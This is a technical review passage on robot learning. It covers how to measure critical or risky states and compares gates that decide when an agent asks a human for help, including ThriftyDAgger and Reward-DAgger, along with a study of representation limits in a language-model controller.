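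A state can be defined as critical if the value of its best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a threshold. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the action values instead. A third option is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. These measures can disagree. In the table below, a robot can walk forward, drift slightly to one side or turn sharply. All three places call for *forward*, so the policy similarity distance between any two of them is 0.

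| Place | Value of forward, drift, sharp turn | Best minus second best | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide floor | 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Narrow ledge | 10, −990, −990 | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Wide path beside a drop | 10, 9, −990 | 1 | 334 | 1,000 |

The wide path is no more dangerous than the floor when measured by the action gap, and as dangerous as the ledge when measured by the worst case. Which measure is right depends on the mistakes the robot makes. A robot that only drifts is safe on the wide path, but one whose network sometimes produces a wild command is not.

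People seem to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how familiar the situation is. Huang and colleagues asked 72 participants whether they would take control from a program playing the table-tennis video game Pong at six moments. Participants tended to take over in the two moments when the ball was about to reach the paddle, and not in the others. Almost half of those who had watched the program act correctly in similar critical moments still took over.

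A policy's own randomness can indicate how much a mistake matters. Huang and colleagues trained a policy to act as randomly as it can while still doing well, so it is nearly random where the choice of action hardly matters and decisive where it matters a lot. In the simplest such policy, with two actions and a temperature of 1, the better action has probability 0.73 if its value is higher by 1, and almost exactly 1 if its value is higher by 10 or more. Total variation would then place a state with a value difference of 1,000 at a distance of 0.27 from a state with a difference of 1, but less than 0.0001 from a state with a difference of 10. The metric could therefore separate trivial mistakes from serious ones, but not serious mistakes from catastrophic ones. With continuous actions, a metric that compares only the mean actions loses even this information.

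In contrast, *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, treats critical states as those where several actions look plausible, and finds that the agent's choices there are clearly more random. The two findings probably describe different stages of learning. A well-trained policy acts less randomly where it has learned that mistakes have serious consequences, while an agent that is still learning acts more randomly when the decision matters.

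The most direct way to measure the harm from mistakes is to introduce them deliberately. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) define the criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward when random actions replace the agent's own for the next *n* steps. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, a single random action had very little effect on the reward at most moments, but sixteen in a row usually reduced it.

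Measuring criticality exactly requires replaying the game many times, so Grushin and colleagues also used a quick substitute, how much the agent's network favours its best action over its worst. By this measure, the last step before a loss ranked among the most critical 5% of all moments in 47% of cases for an agent trained with the A3C algorithm, and in 22% for one trained with APE-X. If criticality had nothing to do with losing, both figures would be about 5%. An overseer who watched only the most critical 5% of moments could therefore miss more than half the losses, and one step before the end may be too late to prevent the others.

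Random actions are also a poor model of some mistakes. Ciftci and colleagues kept a robot's policy fixed and trained a second network to disrupt its actions with small disturbances. They scored each state by how much the worst small disturbance raised the risk of failure. In a hammering task, this score peaked while the gripper lined up with the handle, before it touched anything. Scores based on the variance of the values, or on the gap between the best action's value and the average, peaked during contact.

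To test their score, they disturbed only the steps where it was highest: 5% of steps for stacking cubes and turning taps, 10% for hammering and 30% for inserting a peg. Success rates fell by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 when they disturbed the same share of randomly chosen steps. With 100 runs per condition, some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the high-scoring steps mattered more in all four tasks. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps lowered success rates by at most 3 points, so the damage came from particular wrong movements, which an average over random actions would mostly miss.

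A policy can also make larger errors in the states where errors matter more, as an ordinary imitation policy did in the cube-stacking task. When Ciftci and colleagues trained new policies on critical states more often, the average success rate over the four tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. All the gain came from three tasks, while success at the fourth, inserting a peg, stayed at about 25%.

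## Can risk be added without losing generalization?

The policy similarity metric generalizes partly because it ignores rewards, but ignoring rewards also keeps it from accounting for danger. To account for danger and still generalize, a designer can include the severity of a mistake in the distance, measure risk separately, or make asking for help one of the actions that the distance compares.

### Adding a cost to the distance

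The shared-noise method of Bertran and colleagues works with any pseudometric that compares one state and action with another. The sum of two pseudometrics is also a pseudometric, so a designer can use

G = difference in actions + w · difference in cost

where the weight w is zero or more. Bertran and colleagues didn't test such a sum.

The difference in the penalty for a mistake separates the floor from the ledge, because the penalty for a slip is 1 on the floor and 1,000 on the ledge. With γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of the ten steps add up to about 6.5, so the two starting points are 999 × 6.5 × w apart, or about 6,500w. If the robot slips through its own errors, a difference in reward under the optimal policy wouldn't separate them.

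Suppose a robot trained on the floor asks for help whenever the distance exceeds 0.1. It meets a tiled floor where a slip carries a penalty of 3, a platform where the penalty is 100, and the ledge. Handing over control is worthwhile on the platform and the ledge but not on the tiles, given the penalty used earlier for calling the operator.

| Weight w | Tiled floor | Platform | Ledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
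| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.07 | Misses the platform and the ledge |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.65 | Misses the platform |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 6.5 | Right in all three places |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 6.4 | 65 | False alarm on the tiles |

Any weight between about 0.0002 and 0.008 works here, but that range depends on the threshold, the length of the walk and the units of reward. For example, doubling all the rewards doubles the cost term, so the designer has to halve the weight.

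If the added risk term has weight w, the mistake costs of two states at distance d differ by at most d/w. With w = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.1, the mistake cost in a state that passes the test is at most 100 higher than in the stored state it matches. The bound on copied actions still holds because the risk term can only increase distances.

However, the distance has to be the same in both directions, so a robot trained on the ledge would ask for help on the wide floor, even though it is safer there than on the ledge.

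Adding risk also makes harmless differences in reward affect the distance again. In the two corridors that give rewards of 1 and 3 per correct action, the reward lost by a mistake differs by 3.8 at the start and by 2 one step later, so the two starts, which are true counterparts, are now 5.6w apart. Once w exceeds about 0.28, the first corridor's start can again be closer to the second corridor's middle than to the second corridor's start, even though the middle calls for the other action. Bisimulation made the same wrong match. With a familiarity threshold of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 is already enough to make a robot ask for help in the higher-reward corridor.

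The damage is smaller in the jumping task. A reward difference puts the two jumping points 148w apart, but the value lost to a mistake differs by only about 0.1 between them, so the points still match. The difference is small because a crash loses almost the whole value of about 100 in both versions. Agarwal and colleagues tested only actions alone and rewards alone on this task, so their results don't show how quickly generalization gets worse as the weight grows.

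The harm from a mistake is also hard to learn, since it depends on actions that a good agent rarely takes. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned from rewards alone in a small grid world with dangerous squares. The agent rated every state as poor and couldn't tell risky states from safer ones. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two squares without reaching the goal. An agent with separate safety information explored much more of the grid.

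Averaging can hide a danger even when the rewards are known. Suppose a policy always gets −10 in one state, while in another it gets −1,000 on 1% of its actions and 0 on the rest. Both averages are −10, so the reward difference in the on-policy bisimulation metric is zero. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes comparing the rewards of individual actions before averaging the differences, which gives 19.8 here. But if the program draws the two actions independently, the second state is also 19.8 away from itself. Using the same random noise for both draws would remove that self-distance and keep the 19.8 between the two states.

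### Two gates instead of one

Some earlier systems used familiarity as a proxy for risk. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained several neural networks to drive a car and measured the system's "doubt" by how much their actions disagreed. A human driver took over whenever the car seemed unsafe, and the program set a doubt threshold using the levels recorded at the later takeovers. In simulation, cars that started below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than cars that started above it. Kelly and colleagues expected this because human drivers avoid dangerous places, so those places are rare in the training data. The argument fails if the only route to the goal crosses a ledge, because the ledge then appears in every demonstration and looks familiar.

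Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore used two signals. Their method belongs to a family of imitation methods, named after DAgger, in which an expert shows the right action in states that the learner itself reaches. The robot asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

Novelty is the variance of the actions proposed by five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its own policy. The training target for Q is 1 in goal states and, in all other states, 0.9999 times Q's estimate for the robot's next state and action. Q therefore reflects the robot's own errors, which the policy similarity metric leaves out.

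The supervisor specifies only a budget, such as asking for help on 1% of steps. The program sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past states exceeded. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median of past states. This stricter limit prevents rapid switching between the robot and the human.

Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty alone misses *bottlenecks*, which are familiar states with little room for error, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Disagreement with the human's action is also a poor substitute for risk, because a small difference can matter a lot during a grasp, while a large one may not matter when the gripper is moving through empty space.

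In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method began with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then had 10,000 more steps.

| Method | When the human takes over | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Human actions used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never | 24 | – | 4,004 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot's action predicted to differ from the human's | 24 | 17 | 4,227 |
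| LazyDAgger | Same, with longer takeovers | 48 | 11 | 3,683 |
| HG-DAgger | Human decides | 57 | 20 | 4,392 |
| Novelty gate only | Novel state | 49 | 18 | 3,623 |
| Risk gate only | Risky state | 49 | 12 | 5,242 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novel or risky state | 73 | 20 | 6,840 |

The combination did better than either gate alone, but it also collected nearly twice as many human actions as the novelty gate, so some of the improvement from 49 to 73 could come from more training data. This objection applies less to the results with help, because a robot with both gates asked for help in the right places often enough to succeed every time.

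On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best methods. Participants also found more pairs in a memory game they played between requests for help, 33.0 with ThriftyDAgger and at most 20.9 with the other methods.

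### What the risk gate leaves out

ThriftyDAgger measures risk as the probability of failure, regardless of how bad the failure would be. This measure would separate the bridge with the weak last plank from the one with the strong plank, which the policy similarity metric can't do. But the clumsy robot is as likely to slip on the floor as on the ledge, so the gate would treat both places the same. To separate them, the network would have to estimate the expected loss.

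Replacing the novelty gate with a familiarity score based on policy similarity embeddings (PSEs) could avoid false alarms about new backgrounds, but it could also lead the robot to rely on bad risk estimates. ThriftyDAgger uses its risk estimate only in states that are not novel, because a network's estimates are unreliable far from its training data. PSEs could give the ledge and the floor similar embeddings, so the robot would use its risk estimate at the ledge even though the risk network's training data contained nothing like it.

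If the risk network reads the PSEs, it may have no information about the drop. If it reads the camera image, it can detect the drop, but it can also react to a new carpet. A second novelty check on the camera image would protect the risk estimate but bring back the false alarms that PSEs were meant to remove. With separate gates, the policy can therefore still generalize, but the risk estimate has to generalize on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise warns that gates of this kind are only as good as both of their estimates.

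### Later ways of deciding when to ask

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that disagreement between networks poorly predicts when a human would intervene. In one of their driving examples, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human expert intervened, but the uncertainty signal stayed low. In another, the signal triggered a request for help on a curve the agent could already handle.

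Their method learns a score for how likely the expert is to intervene. The training target is −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the agent's action if it differs too much from the expert's. A second loss passes high scores back to earlier states, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. As the agent comes to agree with the expert, the scores fall and it asks less often.

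With 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, this agent succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. In a grid world with four rooms, it succeeded in 63% of runs and ThriftyDAgger in 42%. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, it asked for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole stretch. Without the loss that passes scores back, success in the driving test fell to 57%. All the experts were neural networks, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond to these requests.

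The argument for a risk gate still applies despite the higher scores. Cai and colleagues train their score on disagreement between actions, so the same disagreement gets the same target on a floor and on a ledge. They also define a safety-critical state as one where the expert brakes or turns hard, which would exclude a ledge that calls for a slow, steady walk.

A gate can also monitor progress on the task instead of the robot's policy. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use a large pretrained model to estimate how much of the task is complete from camera images and a written instruction. The robot asks for help if progress drops sharply over a short period or stalls over a longer one. They compared this gate with five others, including ThriftyDAgger's, on four simulated robot-arm tasks with 150 runs per task. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed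 runs that trigger a request and the share of successful runs that don't. Their gate had the highest score on every task, and the score was always at least 0.96.

Li and colleagues point out that gates tied to a policy need retraining or recalibration whenever the policy changes, while theirs stays the same. But progress drops only after something has gone wrong, which is early enough if the robot has dropped a block but too late if it has stepped off a ledge.

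The helper can also be another policy. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a risk gate that hands control to a second policy trained as a specialist. On one set of simulated tasks, the original policy failed in 1.87% of runs, the specialist in 2.13%, and the gated combination in 1.40%. On a harder set, the rates were 14.40%, 16.30% and 13.30%. The specialist alone failed more often than the original policy on both sets, so the gain came from choosing when to use it. In another environment, the best threshold gave the specialist control all the time, so the gate contributed nothing.

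### Making asking an action

A designer can also add *ask* to the list of actions without changing the metric's formula. Suppose asking has a loss of 0.5 and the robot makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. Going on alone has an expected loss per step of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 on the floor and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on the ledge, so the best action is to go on when on the floor and to ask when on the ledge. The policy similarity distance between the two places is now at least 1, and about 6.5 if the robot asks at each of the ten steps. Contrastive training would push their representations apart, which would favor an encoder that keeps the part of the image showing the drop.

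In general, the robot should ask when

error rate × cost of a mistake > price of asking

With these numbers, the robot should ask for help when a mistake would lose more than 50. The tiled floor, where a slip loses 3, stays at distance 0 from the ordinary floor. The platform and the ledge both call for help, so they are at distance 0 from each other. The two corridors still match, because a 1% chance of losing 1.9 or 5.7 doesn't justify a request. Losses therefore affect the distance only when they change what the robot should do, and the designer doesn't need to choose a weight.

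However, the dividing line is sharp, so a small error in the estimated cost could change the label of a state near the line and push apart states that hardly differ. For example, the distance between states with mistake costs of 49 and 51 is at least 1, although choosing wrongly between going on and asking would lose only 0.01 in either.

Another problem is that the metric compares optimal policies. An optimal policy never slips through its own errors, so it would lose 0.5 by asking and gain nothing. It would therefore walk the ledge without asking, and the metric's distance between the ledge and the floor would still be 0.

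A policy that makes mistakes doesn't fix this by itself. The faulty policies in the jumping task, for example, didn't allow for their own mistakes. Such a policy would go forward with probability 0.99 on both the floor and the ledge, so the distance would again be 0.

The reference must be the best policy that accounts for the agent's own errors. One way to get it is to build the errors into the simulator. When the agent chooses *forward*, the simulator replaces the step with a slip 1% of the time. When it chooses *ask*, the expert takes the step and the agent receives a penalty of 0.5. An optimal policy for this modified environment walks without help on the floor and asks on the ledge.

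This reference depends on the robot's error rate. If that rate fell to 0.05%, walking alone on the ledge would have an expected loss of 0.5 per step, the same as asking. Below that rate, the robot should walk alone, and the distance between the floor and the ledge would return to 0. The designer therefore has to recompute the metric, and perhaps retrain the embeddings, as the robot learns and its error rate changes.

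The error rate also varies between states and is probably highest in unfamiliar ones, where the robot has the least data to estimate it. The robot therefore still needs a measure of novelty, even if it can ask for help. The training environments also have to include some dangerous places. If they contain only floors, *ask* is never the best action, and nothing in training leads the encoder to represent a drop.

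### When one code covers different choices

If an embedding merges two states that call for different decisions about asking, no program that uses only the embedding can handle both correctly. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measured this loss in language models. Their controller decides whether the model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist, based on the written rules that apply to the request and two on/off features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time.

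In one example, two requests fell under the same rules and both features were off. Human raters scored the model's responses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

The controller should assist with the first request and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. But its input is identical in both cases, so it has to make the same choice. The best it can do is refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. This avoids helping with the forgery but denies someone an ordinary service. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, to illustrate the problem.

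They then calculated the same gap over 96 requests on subjects they had not used to select the features. Even the best possible rule using only the two features and the written rules had an average loss 0.117 higher than the lowest possible with full information. With a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, the gap was 0.108. More training of the controller can't close such a gap, because the missing information isn't in its input.

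The code's small size wasn't the cause, since two on/off features can form four combinations and the controller needs only three labels to identify the best of its three choices. But the autoencoder had learned its features to reconstruct the model's activity, not to separate requests by the right response. Training an embedding with a metric that includes *ask* among its actions would target that separation directly, though Li and Shen didn't test this.

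Checking pairs of states isn't always enough to find such conflicts. Suppose asking and assisting are equally good for one request, asking and refusing for a second, and refusing and assisting for a third. Each pair of requests shares a best action, but no action is best for all three. The policy similarity metric can't place all three at distance 0, because it follows a single policy that picks one action for each request. Li and Shen built this case by hand. The one candidate they found among natural requests disappeared when they generated and scored new responses.
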